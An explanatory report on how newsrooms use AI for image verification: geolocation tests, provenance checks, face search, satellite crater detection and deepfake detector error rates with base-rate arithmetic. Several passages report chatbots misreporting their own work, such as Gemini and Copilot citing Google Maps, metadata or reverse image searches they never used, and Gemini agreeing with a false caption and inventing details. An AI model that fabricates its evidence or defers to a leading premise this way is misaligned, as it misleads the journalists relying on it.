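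Investigators also have to save what they find. Belghith and colleagues list the traditional steps, in order, as discovery, verification, preservation and publication. Mnemonic, an organisation that archives evidence of human rights violations, captures and preserves material before verifying it, according to Exposing the Invisible's *Open Source Research Methods*. Saving a copy first helps because a post may disappear while somebody is still checking it. An investigator may also need the file years later for a court, whereas a fact-checker can often publish a verdict once the evidence is strong enough.

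Browne's team also publishes its work differently. It tries to take viewers through the evidence and sometimes adds a section on methods or posts a thread about them. He says this openness can attract people who know more about the event. It also lets outsiders look for mistakes, which even experienced teams make. After an explosion at al-Ahli Arab Hospital in Gaza in October 2023, visual investigators at several organisations analysed the same footage and reached conflicting conclusions, and some later amended their work. In CJR's *The Future of Visual Investigations, If We Can’t Trust Our Eyes*, Browne calls the episode "disappointing" and points out that copies of a video can have altered frame rates, so an analyst without the original may miss a detonation.

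Speed can weaken these safeguards. When federal agents' accounts of the shootings of Alex Pretti and Renee Good were likely to be contested, the investigative group Bellingcat published its findings as it made them instead of waiting a day for a full article. Its founder, Eliot Higgins, told CJR that he expected the US government to make false statements and wanted to pre-empt them. That may have been the right choice, but publishing in instalments gives colleagues less time to challenge the analysis.

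### How well can a chatbot locate a photograph?

Geolocating a picture means working out where it was taken. Georgia Tech (2026) describes how Radu Casapu, the reigning world champion of the game GeoGuessr, does this with a picture of a country road. A white house with a red hipped roof suggests Spain or Portugal. Trees that look like eucalyptus point to northern Portugal or Galicia, in north-western Spain. The signposts are flat and wide, a common design in Spain but not in Portugal, so he chooses Galicia.

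A chatbot's answer usually looks similar, naming a place and listing the clues that supposedly led there. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the clues deserve as much trust as the place. Casapu and two other top players examined 500 Google Street View scenes and wrote 800 explanations between them. The researchers gave the same scenes to nine AI models and recorded how often each named the right country. A language model then compared each point in an AI explanation with the experts' points and scored the explanation out of 100. The score fell if the explanation included irrelevant clues or left out important ones.

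| | Right country | Agreement with an expert's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Three human experts | 90.0% to 97.3% | 56.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.2% | 43.4 |
| GPT-5 | 88.4% | 42.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.8% | 43.7 |
| Llama 3.2 (11B) | 58.4% | 24.0 |
| A language model that knew the place but had no picture | not tested | 18.1 |

The best models were nearly as good as champions at naming the country. The models' explanations were weaker, but the gap is hard to interpret because even the experts chose different clues. A low score can mean that the model cited a correct clue that the expert left out. The bottom row shows a more revealing result: Llama's explanations scored only about six points higher than those of a model that made up its clues without seeing the scene.

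Gemini 2.5 Pro placed a Czech road in Germany because it mistook a roadside post for a specifically German design. For a village in Ukraine, it named the right country but cited a Google Maps search as confirmation of the exact location, although it had no access to Google Maps. James Hays, one of the researchers, suspects that models recognise a place from many features at once and then look for evidence to support the answer. Some of that evidence is invented, so verifiers should check the place itself and give little weight to the model's reasons.

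The test also has limits for news work. Every scene came from Street View, so the test excluded places that Google's cameras haven't covered. Naming a country is also much easier than finding the street where a missile landed.

Bellingcat's tests are closer to an investigator's task. In 2023 it gave two early chatbots, Bing and Bard, a photograph and its city and date, and asked for exact coordinates. Both needed a lot of prompting to produce even a halfway satisfactory answer, according to GIJN. By June 2025 the tools were much better. Bellingcat ran 500 tests using 25 of its staff's holiday photographs, and OpenAI's o4-mini-high came first, ahead of Google Lens.

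Two months later, Bellingcat repeated the exercise with 24 models, according to GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*. It dropped five photographs that its earlier article had included, because publishing them could have given the answers away. It scored each response from 0 (no attempt) to 10 (a correct and specific place). Google's AI Mode did best, and most models invented something at some point. GPT-5 did considerably worse than the older o4-mini-high, and in one case named the wrong country for a street that o4-mini-high had identified.

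Newer models have since replaced those in the test, so its ranking is now of little use. But the fall in OpenAI's results shows that a newsroom can't assume an update has improved a tool for its own purposes. OpenAI had also withdrawn o4-mini-high by then, so investigators could no longer rerun their earlier searches on that model.

### Why is a location guess easier to check than a detector's score?

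One of Bellingcat's photographs showed a hotel on the shore at Noordwijk, in the Netherlands, with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. Many of the older models placed it in Scheveningen, another Dutch seaside town with a Ferris wheel. The more expensive versions of GPT-5 placed it on a beach in France. Only AI Mode correctly identified Noordwijk.

A reporter could check the chatbot's answers without knowing how it works. They could reject "Scheveningen" in a few minutes, because pictures of the town show its wheel on a pier, not among dunes. For "Noordwijk", they could look for the hotel on a map, count its floors and windows in other photographs, and see whether the wheel would appear on the correct side of the hotel from the beach.

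If an AI tool says a picture was taken in Noordwijk, a reporter can compare the picture with the town. A wrong town might share one feature with the picture, but it is very unlikely to share the roof line, the spacing of the lamp posts and the shape of the hills behind them. The reporter can't check a score of 87% from an AI-image detector in this way, because the score summarises a pattern inside the model. They can only look for other signs, such as odd fingers, or run a second detector.

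A fairly inaccurate tool can still be useful for geolocation. If a chatbot is wrong half the time and the reporter checks every answer properly, the errors waste the reporter's time but don't reach publication. Higgins made the same point in 2025 when he compared the new models to an electric whisk that does the same job faster, adding that "either way you've got to check if your peaks are stiff" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

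Checking a chatbot's location guess against satellite images or street photographs requires a specific guess, because "rural Germany" leaves a reporter with thousands of roads to compare. Even a guess that names a village may be impossible to check if the village has no recent satellite image or street photographs. The check works better if the reporter also looks for details that the chatbot didn't mention. Someone who confirms only the church and the red roof from the chatbot's list may not notice that a river that should be there is missing.

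A leading question can cause an AI tool to give a wrong answer. In tests for Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT’s core assumptions. Here’s how journalists should adapt*, three WITNESS staff members showed Gemini a photograph of a missile strike in Kyiv. Gemini identified it correctly when they asked a neutral question. When they said they had read that it showed the Los Angeles fires and asked for confirmation, Gemini agreed and made up details. Reporters should therefore ask where a picture comes from without including the caption they are checking.

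Confirming a location doesn't show that footage is authentic. The same team generated a video of a deserted area at the Gaza border, and ChatGPT suggested the real crossings at Erez and Kerem Shalom as possible locations without flagging the scene as artificial. ChatGPT and Gemini both treated a generated picture of Times Square as genuine and described its landmarks. The time of a picture is just as easy to get wrong. The team edited a photograph of a supermarket in Kut, Iraq, to show the building intact on 15 October 2025. Gemini responded that the shadows matched the time on the picture. It mentioned that the building had burned down that July only when the team asked whether it still looked like that.

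Human investigators have the same difficulty with more convincing fakes. In June 2025, Iranian state media circulated a video of an Israeli strike on Borhan Street in Tajirish. One investigator found the precise coordinates of the two strikes, and several fact-checkers declared the video genuine. But specialists who used AI detection tools pointed to local blurring and to the odd way the blast affected people and motorcycles. Nobody disputed that the strike happened, but the WITNESS team treats the video as an unsolved case. Matching the street showed that such an event could have happened there, but not that the recording was authentic.

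### Can chatbots trace where an image came from?

Verifiers also ask chatbots about an image's whole history, including when it was taken, who took it and whether it is real, but the results have been much worse. For CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos*, the Tow Center at Columbia University tested seven chatbots in 2025 with ten authentic photographs from well-known news agencies and newspapers. Only 14 of 280 answers gave the correct location, date and photographer. The best model, a version of GPT-5, did so just over a quarter of the time.

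A reverse image search could have found these photographs quickly. Most of the chatbots seemed to describe the picture in words and search for those words instead of matching the picture itself, and one description can fit many different scenes. One model confused an earthquake-damaged kitchen in Morocco with a shelled kitchen in Ukraine, since both matched a description of a partly collapsed ceiling. Grok detected a Spanish number plate in a photograph of the 2024 Valencia floods but gave more weight to a shirt that read "Venice Beach", and placed the scene in Venice, Italy.

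Some chatbots also misreported how they had reached their answers. Copilot attributed a photograph of earthquake damage in Myanmar to "John Smith" and placed it at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. It cited reverse image searches, metadata and copyright records as support, but the uploaded screenshot contained no metadata. Every model labelled at least one of the ten real photographs as AI-generated.

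Full Fact ran a longer trial on false claims that were circulating. From February 2026, its reporters wrote a neutral question about a claim they were checking and put it to ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models just before publishing the article and again afterwards. In the first five months, they identified 39 major errors, most of them about images and videos.

ChatGPT, Grok and one Gemini model accepted a fake picture of a window on a Ryanair plane as real, while Gemini 3.1 Pro dismissed genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated. Gemini 3.1 Pro also mistook a religious procession in Poland for a protest in Southampton. ChatGPT wrongly placed a video of a fire in Glasgow on a street in Tel Aviv, and its answer looked researched because it included a date and the name of an Israeli news outlet.

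Full Fact's count of 39 errors can't be converted into an error rate, because Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked and one entry on its list can cover several wrong answers. For example, all three chatbots, including two Gemini models, accepted the same generated picture of Earth from the Artemis II mission, and the list counts this as one error. Of the 39 entries, 33 are from before publication and six are from afterwards.

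OpenAI and Google raised reasonable objections to Full Fact's method. Full Fact reached the models through an API, a channel for software developers, which OpenAI said was not the usual ChatGPT experience. OpenAI also objected that the questions linked to social media posts instead of including the image files. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date, and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. But Google ran that retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when published fact-checks may have been available to the models. Several chatbots did correct themselves after Full Fact published its articles, sometimes citing them. A fact-checker working on a new claim can't rely on this, because there is no published fact-check yet for the chatbot to use.

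In an earlier test, Full Fact examined Google Lens, which many fact-checkers already use. Lens sometimes shows an AI-written summary above its search results. In 2025 Full Fact used it to search for stills from misleading videos it had already checked. For at least ten clips, the summaries either failed to identify the footage as inauthentic or contained other false claims, according to Northern Times' *Fact check*. Four summaries repeated the false claim that had spread with the clip. One described a crowd on a beach, apparently in Goa, as being on Dover Beach, matching a false story about asylum seekers.

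Google said the summary was wrong because it drew on search results that had matched the picture to posts with false captions. If so, the summary is least reliable for a viral fake, because the false caption may appear on more pages than the correction. The links below the summary can still lead a fact-checker to an earlier copy of the picture.

### What can face search establish?

Face search compares one face with a large collection and returns pictures of similar faces, usually with links to the pages where they appeared. Face comparison estimates whether two pictures show the same person. Journalists surveyed in May 2026 named PimEyes, the service that RTVE used, among their tools, according to BECID's *AI and OSINT Tool Use Among Journalists*. The survey summary doesn't give the number of respondents, so it can't show how common the use of PimEyes is.

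Searching a large collection of faces is riskier than comparing two pictures, because each additional comparison is another chance of a false match. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program wrongly matches two strangers once in every million comparisons. It will seldom make that mistake when an investigator gives it two pictures, but a search through 500 million faces would return about 500 strangers, and the right person may not be in the collection.

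Human checking is also weaker for faces than for places. An investigator who compares the two faces again and finds them alike learns little, because the program chose the second picture for its likeness to the first. The match is only a lead until evidence other than the face supports it. The linked page may give a name, and the person's other posts may show the same tattoo or a visit to the right town in the right week.

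Neither BECID's survey nor the interviews by Belghith and colleagues tested accuracy, so they can't show how often investigators accept a wrong match from dedicated face-search software. Some people also ask general chatbots to identify faces. In the Tow Center's test, most models mistook Pope Leo XIV for one of his predecessors, usually Francis, and then gave the wrong date and photographer as well. CJR suggests this may be because the models were trained on far more pictures of earlier popes. Chatbots could likewise mistake an obscure soldier for a famous one who looks similar.

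People have identified the wrong person without AI. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, volunteers studied photographs online and misidentified a suspect. Some novices publicly named the wrong people after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Belghith and colleagues contrast these novices with the researcher John Scott-Railton, who took his findings to the FBI and urged his followers not to post unconfirmed names. His work led directly to two arrests.

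His caution makes sense because misidentifying a person can do more harm than misidentifying a place. A newsroom can correct a wrong street in a caption, but if it publishes a wrong name, strangers may threaten that person long before they see the correction. Investigators who use face search therefore need a rule about what they may publish, as well as a way to check the match.

Torres Sepulveda and Yolum (2025), in *Symposium on Open Source Investigation Labs*, suggest that generative AI could sharpen low-resolution images from conflict zones and make faces easier to identify, as long as investigators are open about using it. Openness wouldn't solve the main problem with searching for such a face, which is that if the model fills in a missing nose or jaw, the search may find a real person who resembles the invented face.

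### How does AI find craters in satellite images?

Object detection works best when many examples exist and people can define clearly what they are looking for. Torres Sepulveda and Yolum contrast cats, which appear in huge numbers of labelled pictures, with a new type of weapon, which may appear in hardly any. BuzzFeed News tested whether a model could find unknown detention facilities in China, where many such facilities shared features visible from above. Browne says that the largest bombs leave distinctive craters in sandy ground, and that these are easier to detect than more complex shapes with inconsistent features.

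In December 2023 his team published *Visual Evidence Shows Israel Dropped 2,000-Pound Bombs Where It Ordered Gaza's Civilians* in The New York Times. Israel had told civilians to move to southern Gaza for safety, and the reporters wanted to know whether it was using some of its largest bombs there. They programmed an AI tool to search satellite images of the area for craters.

The tool marked more than 1,600 possible craters. Reporters examined every one and removed the false hits, which included shadows, water towers and craters from an earlier conflict. They measured the remaining craters and looked for those roughly 40 feet (12 metres) or more across, because experts said that typically only 2,000-pound bombs leave craters of that size. They found 208 of these in satellite imagery and drone footage.

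That is about 13% of the candidates. The other 87% were not necessarily the tool's mistakes, since many may have been real craters that were too small. The published numbers don't separate small craters from shadows and water towers, so nobody can calculate a false positive rate from them.

In the manual review, reporters looked at the places the tool had marked, so they could remove its false hits but wouldn't necessarily notice craters it had missed. To estimate how many it missed, they would have had to search a random sample of the unmarked ground by eye. Missed craters matter little for this story because they would only make the true total higher. They would matter much more if a newsroom used the same method to report that an area had *not* been bombed.

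CNN carried out a separate search with the AI company Synthetaic. Qiblawi, Goodwin and colleagues report more than 500 craters over 12 metres wide from the first month of the war in Gaza. The total is higher than the *Times*'s, but the *Times* looked only at the south, so the two counts don't conflict. Each supports the other's evidence that very large bombs were used, although both infer a bomb's weight from the width of its crater. Better image recognition wouldn't fix that inference if it were unsound.

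Torres Sepulveda and Yolum see another advantage in conventional detection models. Such a model can return the same marks each time it processes the same image, so another team with the model and the images can repeat the search. A chatbot's answer may change between attempts. Torres Sepulveda and Yolum advise investigators to treat generative AI as an experiment or use it to help build conventional tools. Repeating a search would also repeat its mistakes, such as marking a water tower as a crater, until someone checked the image.

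The supply of satellite images may become a bigger problem than the software. In April 2026 the satellite company Planet Labs stopped releasing daily images of the Middle East, according to CJR. Krishna Karra, a Bloomberg journalist who works with satellite data, says that many of the images a Chinese company published early in the Iran conflict seemed to be other firms' pictures, recoloured or enlarged with AI. Such enlargement could add or remove the marks that a crater detector looks for. Karra prefers to analyse long series of images of the same place instead of a single "before and after" pair. A shadow will move or change length between dates, while a crater should stay where it is until somebody fills it in.

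## How often are detectors wrong on the material newsrooms receive?

Reporters can't check a detector's score against a real place, as they can a guess about a town or a crater, so the score's value depends on how often the detector is wrong. The two main measures are the share of fakes it catches and the share of authentic items it wrongly flags, called the false positive rate. In recent tests on pictures that had spread online, most detectors wrongly flagged fewer than one in five authentic pictures, but many missed more than half of the fakes. Results for the same product also varied widely between tests.

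### How did detectors do on fakes that had spread online?

*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on political images and videos from social media, mostly about the United States. The authentic items included pictures that people had wrongly called fake, the kind of case a newsroom has to settle. Ten professional labellers judged each item by eye, and specialists in political deepfakes then checked the doubtful ones against fact-checks and the political context. In September 2025, the researchers ran 232 images through nine commercial detectors and 173 videos through three.

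The results give the share of fakes that each tool accepted as real but no false positive rate, which readers can work out from the other numbers. One chatbot model labelled every picture as fake and had an accuracy of 86.21%, which fits a set of 200 fakes and 32 authentic pictures. (The methods section gives 214 and 18, but those counts don't match the results.) Hive's accuracy of 83.62% therefore means 194 correct answers out of 232. Hive missed 37 fakes and caught 163, so its other 31 correct answers were authentic pictures, and it wrongly flagged one of the 32.

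| Tool | Accuracy | Fakes missed | Authentic pictures wrongly flagged (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality Defender | 93.5% | 5.5% | 4 of 32 |
| Is It AI | 89.6% | 12.0% | 0 of 31 |
| AI or Not | 89.2% | 12.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Hive | 83.6% | 18.5% | 1 of 32 |
| Winston | 61.6% | 43.5% | 2 of 32 |
| Deepfake Detector | 49.6% | 58.5% | 0 of 32 |
| A program that always answers "fake" | 86.2% | 0% | 32 of 32 |

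The table leaves out two tools that rejected some of the files and one whose percentages don't yield whole numbers of pictures.

Reality Defender had the highest accuracy but also the most false positives. With so few authentic pictures, the difference between one false positive and four could easily be chance. The miss rates are also hard to interpret, because the labellers counted memes, cartoons and Photoshop edits as fake. If a tool correctly found no AI in a Photoshop edit, the test still recorded a missed fake.

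The commercial tools did worse on video. Hive missed about two-thirds of the 141 fake videos. (The paper's discussion describes this figure as the share of authentic videos that Hive flagged, but in the table it is the share of fakes that Hive accepted.) AI or Not missed only 17% of the fakes but, by the same calculation, wrongly flagged 19 of the 32 authentic videos. All three video tools were less accurate than a program that always answers "fake" would be.

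Research detectors, which are usually free, also did poorly. Lin and colleagues measured how often a detector scores a random fake higher than a random authentic item, a measure called the AUC. Guessing gives 50%. The best of 15 academic and government detectors reached 75% on images. One government-funded detector, built to recognise images from an older type of generator, classified more than 99% of the fake images as authentic.

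In October 2026, a larger test, *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), used 600 AI-generated or AI-edited pictures from news sites, fact-checks and social media, along with 638 authentic photographs of similar subjects. It included a fake only if there was evidence about that particular picture, such as its creator's admission or the unedited original. Ten research detectors caught an average of 28% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 12% of the photographs. Eight general-purpose chatbot models did better, catching 52% and wrongly flagging 6%. The best of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, caught 60% and wrongly flagged 1.6%.

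All ten of these research detectors scored lower on the new pictures than their average on older test sets. One averaged 95% across eight older sets, counting fakes and authentic pictures equally, but only 61% on the new ones.

The chatbots' advantage may not carry over to breaking news. One model rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because it had information that the sign had survived the fires. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that some models may already have been exposed to the pictures, which circulated widely. The surrounding post also helped the chatbots. For 126 fakes that came inside a post, cropping out the text and buttons lowered the chatbots' average catch rate by 13 percentage points and raised the research detectors' by five. In one case, GPT-5.6 rejected a picture of a train because it detected a watermark from the video generator Sora, then accepted the picture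 after the crop removed the mark.

A verifier could therefore give a detector only the picture and show a chatbot the whole post. But a false caption can mislead a chatbot, as happened in the earlier test with the Kyiv missile strike, so it is worth also asking it about the cropped picture alone.

Yu and colleagues included no dedicated commercial detectors. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on deliberately difficult pictures, 79 fake and 21 authentic. Reality Defender caught 84% of the fakes and wrongly flagged two authentic pictures. Hive flagged no authentic pictures but caught only 30% of the fakes, compared with 82% in the test by Lin and colleagues. Most of the *VendorBench-100* pictures were 256 pixels or less on the longer side, which may explain part of Hive's drop.

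Hive missed most of the fakes in that test largely because of where the threshold was set. Its AUC was 90%, so it usually gave fakes higher scores than authentic pictures, but most fakes still scored below the researchers' cut-off of 0.5. Hive's own recommended threshold of 0.9 would have caught no more of them.

False positive rates vary just as much. *REALIS* (2026) reports that detectors wrongly flagged 16% of authentic images on average, in tests on sets of at least 50,000. The detector AIDE flagged less than 1%, and Effort flagged between 52% and 59%. When Yu and colleagues tested detectors with the same names on their news photographs, AIDE wrongly flagged 12% and Effort 21%. The two teams may have used different versions of the detectors, so the choice of photographs may not explain the whole difference.

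### How did free tools compare with an experienced investigator?

Small newsrooms often depend on free websites, including forensic filters whose output users must interpret themselves. *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?* (Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues, 2026) compared three sets of these filters with three AI classifiers. Two investigators with law enforcement experience tested the filters on 100 images and the classifiers on a different 150. One investigator also judged the second set by eye before any tool had processed it, without knowing which images were fake.

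| | Fakes caught | Authentic pictures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Filters, 100 images** | | |
| Forensically | 83% | 30% |
| FotoForensics | 84% | 43% |
| InVID & WeVerify | 87% | 62% |
| **Classifiers, 150 images** | | |
| FaceOnLive | 70% | 8% |
| Bitmind | 52% | 8% |
| DecopyAI | 48% | 7% |
| One investigator, by eye | 94% | 7% |

(The text of the paper gives 83% for InVID's catch rate, while its table gives 87%.)

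The filters led investigators to suspect far too many authentic pictures. In one example, InVID's filters highlighted a brightly coloured object in an untouched photograph because it contrasted with the background. Forensically, which searches for copied areas, matched repeated features of a building. A newsroom that treated every bright patch as evidence of editing would reject much genuine material. These rates reflect both the tool and the person using it, so someone with more or less practice might read the same maps differently.

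The classifiers missed many fakes, and their success depended heavily on the generator. DecopyAI caught all ten faces generated by StyleGAN3 but only one of ten from StarGAN2. All three classifiers missed all ten images from HeyGen, a commercial service that makes talking avatars.

The investigator caught more fakes than the classifiers but was no better at recognising authentic pictures. Common clues included mismatched irises and teeth without gaps. Newer generators may make fewer such mistakes, so this advantage could shrink. Only one person was tested, and only on the classifiers' set, so the result doesn't show that people outperform the filters. The investigators weren't journalists, and the pictures came mainly from research datasets instead of social media. In a later conference abstract, Rettinger and colleagues recommend the tools for early sorting but not as evidence on their own.

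Journalists have found broadly similar results in their own tests. Reporters ran more than 1,000 scans on over a dozen detectors and chatbots for The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026). The tools were generally better at recognising authentic images than fakes. They did well on sound, and the commercial services Sensity and Resemble.ai recognised AI-generated voices and music even after heavy alteration.

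Free audio tools gave less reassuring results. In August 2025, two journalists at the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle tested several on ten recordings for DW Innovation's *Synthetic Audio Detectors Put to the Test*. Hiya, which is available through the InVID plug-in, was right about four, wrong about three and inconclusive on three. Deepfake Total was right about seven, wrong about one and inconclusive on two. The DeepFake-o-meter has six audio models, and their scores for the same clip sometimes ranged from 0.1% to 99%. Ten recordings are too few to rank the tools, but they show how often a reporter might not get a usable answer.

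### Why do detectors fail on this material?

Specialists with better tools also get inconclusive results. WITNESS reports that some of the most advanced detectors gave no reliable result in 36% of the cases its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force analysed. *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (Roca, Postiglione and colleagues, 2025) describes a public test set that includes some of these cases and has a third label, "inconsistent", for files on which the experts couldn't reach a conclusion. Tests that contain only clearly labelled fakes and photographs leave out such files.

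**Compression and re-recording.** Investigators confirmed the location of the Borhan Street video, but its authenticity remains unsettled. Wojciak and anlen report that somebody made the video by playing security camera footage on a monitor and filming the screen. The new file has none of the original metadata, and its pixels carry the marks of the screen and the second camera. Each upload then compresses the file again, discarding more of the fine detail that a detector examines. Re-recording and compression can remove a generator's traces from a fake and add artificial-looking flaws to authentic footage.

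Even small changes to a file can alter a detector's result. The Reuters Institute article describes a 2024 test in which a detector labelled a well-known deepfake of Barack Obama "not a deepfake" after the testers lowered its resolution and cut off the end. The head of the detection company ZeroGPT told NewsGuard that compression, blur and high contrast can also cause detectors to flag authentic news photographs as AI-generated.

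Lin and colleagues found that blurring or compressing their political images further made little difference to most detectors. They suggest that social media had already degraded the images. If so, a reporter gains little by protecting a poor copy from further damage, and should look for the earliest upload or ask the person who filmed the event for the original.

**Scenes without faces.** Borhan Street was also difficult because developers built many detectors to analyse faces, which makes them poorly suited to explosions, fires and night-time operations. Wojciak and anlen describe the same problem with a video of the bombing of Evin prison in Tehran. Incode, one of the commercial tools that Lin and colleagues tested, rejects a picture if it finds no face or only a very small one. Users can easily notice a rejection, but a tool that was trained mainly on faces and accepts the picture anyway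 can return a confident score with little basis.

This limitation comes from the training, and some tools handle scenes well. In the test by Rettinger and colleagues, FaceOnLive detected all 20 generated crime scenes but missed some of the faces.

**Small edits inside real images.** Image editors can now replace a selected area with generated content, which is called inpainting. The edit may barely change a detector's score for the whole image, as with the swapped number plate. Inpainting also leaves different traces from full generation, according to Roca and colleagues. The Force had this problem with a picture of Nigerian officials at a development conference in Japan and another of Ukrainian children holding signs about the Azov military unit. Editing can also cause false positives, as when a tool flagged a Georgian protest video because somebody had added a blur and a red circle.

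Yu and colleagues tested 24 models on 20 edited pictures and the original photographs. To succeed, a model had to accept the original and reject the edit. For 17 of the 20 pairs, most of the models accepted both. One edit removed two vehicles parked in front of a shop, and somebody submitted it as proof that a fire hazard was gone. No model told the two versions apart, though a reporter who found the original would see the difference at once.

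**Noisy audio.** The Force received an alleged recording of Bolivia's former president Evo Morales planning to disrupt elections. It was a copy, made by re-recording the leaked audio as it played on another device, which adds room noise and the faults of a second microphone. Background noise and overlapping speech also lower detectors' confidence. When only part of a recording is artificial, a single overall score can hide it. DW Innovation found that Hiya's overall percentage could contradict its second-by-second graph, so verifiers should check both.

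**Languages and formats missing from the training data.** In Cambodia, a leaked clip appeared to show a former prime minister ordering an assassination. Some tools couldn't analyse it because they didn't support Khmer, anlen reports. In Sudan, a supposed walkie-talkie transmission appeared to capture military leaders ordering attacks on civilians. Walkie-talkies carry a narrow range of frequencies and add static, and the detectors had not been trained on such recordings. The analysts rightly reported low confidence instead of a verdict. A free website might have returned a percentage without warning that its detector had not been trained on the format. Detectors have the same difficulty with new generators, as the HeyGen results show.

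The Force's cases show that these problems occur but are less useful for measuring them. The Cambodian clip was noisy, heavily compressed and in Khmer, so nobody can say how much each factor mattered. To separate them, researchers would need to test clean and degraded copies of the same recordings in several languages.

### How likely is a flagged picture to be fake?

Even if a newsroom knew a detector's error rates exactly, it would need one more number to interpret a flag, namely the base rate. Let *s* be the share of fakes that the detector catches, *f* its false positive rate and *p* the base rate. Then:

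P(fake | flagged) = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The numerator is the share of all incoming pictures that are fake and flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share that are authentic but flagged by mistake.

Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of authentic pictures, so *s* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.10. If half of the incoming pictures are fake, then out of 1,000 pictures it flags 450 fakes and 50 authentic ones, and a flag means a 90% chance that the picture is fake. If only 5% are fake, it flags 45 fakes and 95 authentic pictures:

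0.90 × 0.05 / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.045 / 0.140 ≈ 0.32

The same detector, with the same error rates, is now wrong about two-thirds of the pictures it flags.

The next table applies the formula to Yu and colleagues' results. B-Free was the best overall of the ten research detectors they tested, and FakeVLM is a chatbot-style model trained to find fakes. The last column gives the chance that a picture the detector labelled authentic is fake.

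| Detector | *s* | *f* | Flagged, *p* = 0.50 | Flagged, *p* = 0.05 | Labelled authentic, *p* = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 90% | 10% | 90% | 32% | 10% |
| Average of ten research detectors | 28% | 12% | 70% | 11% | 45% |
| B-Free | 36% | 3% | 92% | 38% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60% | 1.6% | 97% | 67% | 29% |
| FakeVLM | 67% | 50% | 57% | 7% | 40% |

When fakes are rare, the false positive rate matters most. FakeVLM catches nearly twice as many fakes as B-Free, but it also flags half of the authentic photographs. When only 5% of pictures are fake, a picture FakeVLM flags is therefore much less likely to be fake than one B-Free flags. An "authentic" result may also add little, as the last column shows. When half of the pictures are fake, an average research detector's "authentic" label lowers the chance that a picture is fake only from 50% to 45%.

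Newsrooms rarely know their base rate, and it differs between types of material. A picture from a photographer who has worked with the desk for years is much less likely to be fake than one from an account opened last week. Contextual verification therefore affects what a flag means. If three independent videos show the same fire, a reporter has good reason to start with a low *p* and treat a flag on one of them as a probable mistake.

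The calculation also assumes that *s* and *f* hold for the pictures in question. A reporter may suspect a photograph because the skin looks too smooth, but a phone's processing may have caused both the smoothness and the detector's high score. The flag would then add no new evidence to the reporter's suspicion.

### Why is an advertised accuracy figure not enough?

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct. In the same symbols:

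accuracy = *sp* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)

Accuracy depends on how many fakes the testers included, and it combines two errors that matter differently to a newsroom: missing a fake and flagging an authentic picture. A program that labels everything fake scores 79% on the set by Deshmukh and colleagues, but would score 5% in an inbox where one picture in 20 is fake. Labeling everything authentic would score 95% in that inbox while catching no fakes.

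A promotional item in The Hacker News (2025) advertised Incode's detector with an image accuracy of 91.07%, taken from the test by Lin and colleagues. In the same test, the detector's AUC was 52.70%, so its scores separated fakes from authentic pictures barely better than guessing. The accuracy figure can be correct and still mislead, because most of the test pictures were fake. It also covers only the pictures that Incode accepted, which excludes those without a usable face.

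Lin and colleagues note that several companies claim more than 98% or 99% accuracy, but four of the tools they tested scored below 65%. The companies may have reported their results honestly but tested on cleaner files or images from familiar generators. Test sets can also contain accidental clues. *Déjà VAE* (2026) describes a set called Chameleon in which the files' metadata could help a detector tell fakes from photographs without properly examining the pictures.

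A vendor should disclose the threshold, the kind of pictures in the test, and the catch rate and false positive rate separately, with the number of pictures behind each rate. The number of pictures matters because a detector that wrongly flags 10% of authentic pictures would still flag none in a test of 21 about one time in nine. Hive flagged none of the 21 authentic pictures it was tested on, but this is weak evidence that it rarely raises false alarms.

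A newsroom can measure a detector's false positive rate itself. It can send a few hundred of its staff's photographs through the messaging app its sources use, run the received copies through the detector and count the flags. The sample should include fires, crowds and night scenes as well as portraits. The catch rate is harder to measure because the newsroom needs confirmed fakes, and the detector's developers may already have trained it on the famous ones.

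## What should a verifier conclude when detectors disagree?

A newsroom that doubts one detector's result can easily run another, but the two often disagree. When two similar detectors give opposite answers, the chance that the picture is fake barely changes, so the verifier has to rely on other evidence. If both detectors flag the picture, that is stronger evidence than one flag, but how much stronger depends on whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

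### How often did five detectors agree on pictures of the Iran war?

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, ran a small audit in spring 2026 that shows how often this happens. The audit, reported in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026), started with 15 authentic images related to the war between the United States and Iran. Most came from news agencies and newspapers, and some were Google Earth satellite images.

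They used ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok to make two edited versions of each image. For the light edit, they asked for better lighting and a blurred background. The heavy edit changed what the image appeared to show, for example by adding a missile hitting a ship or smoke over a nuclear site. They ran all 45 images through five detectors and counted any score of 50% or more as "AI-generated".

| Detector | Authentic images flagged (of 15) | Light edits flagged (of 15) | Heavy edits flagged (of 15) |
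|---|---|---|---|
| Hive | 0 | 4 | 9 or 11 |
| Sightengine | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| AI or Not | 1 | 13 | 15 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| ScamAI | 6 | 14 | 12 |

(The audit reports light edits only as percentages, converted here to counts. For Hive's heavy edits it gives both "nine" and 73.33%, which do not match, since 73.33% of 15 is 11.)

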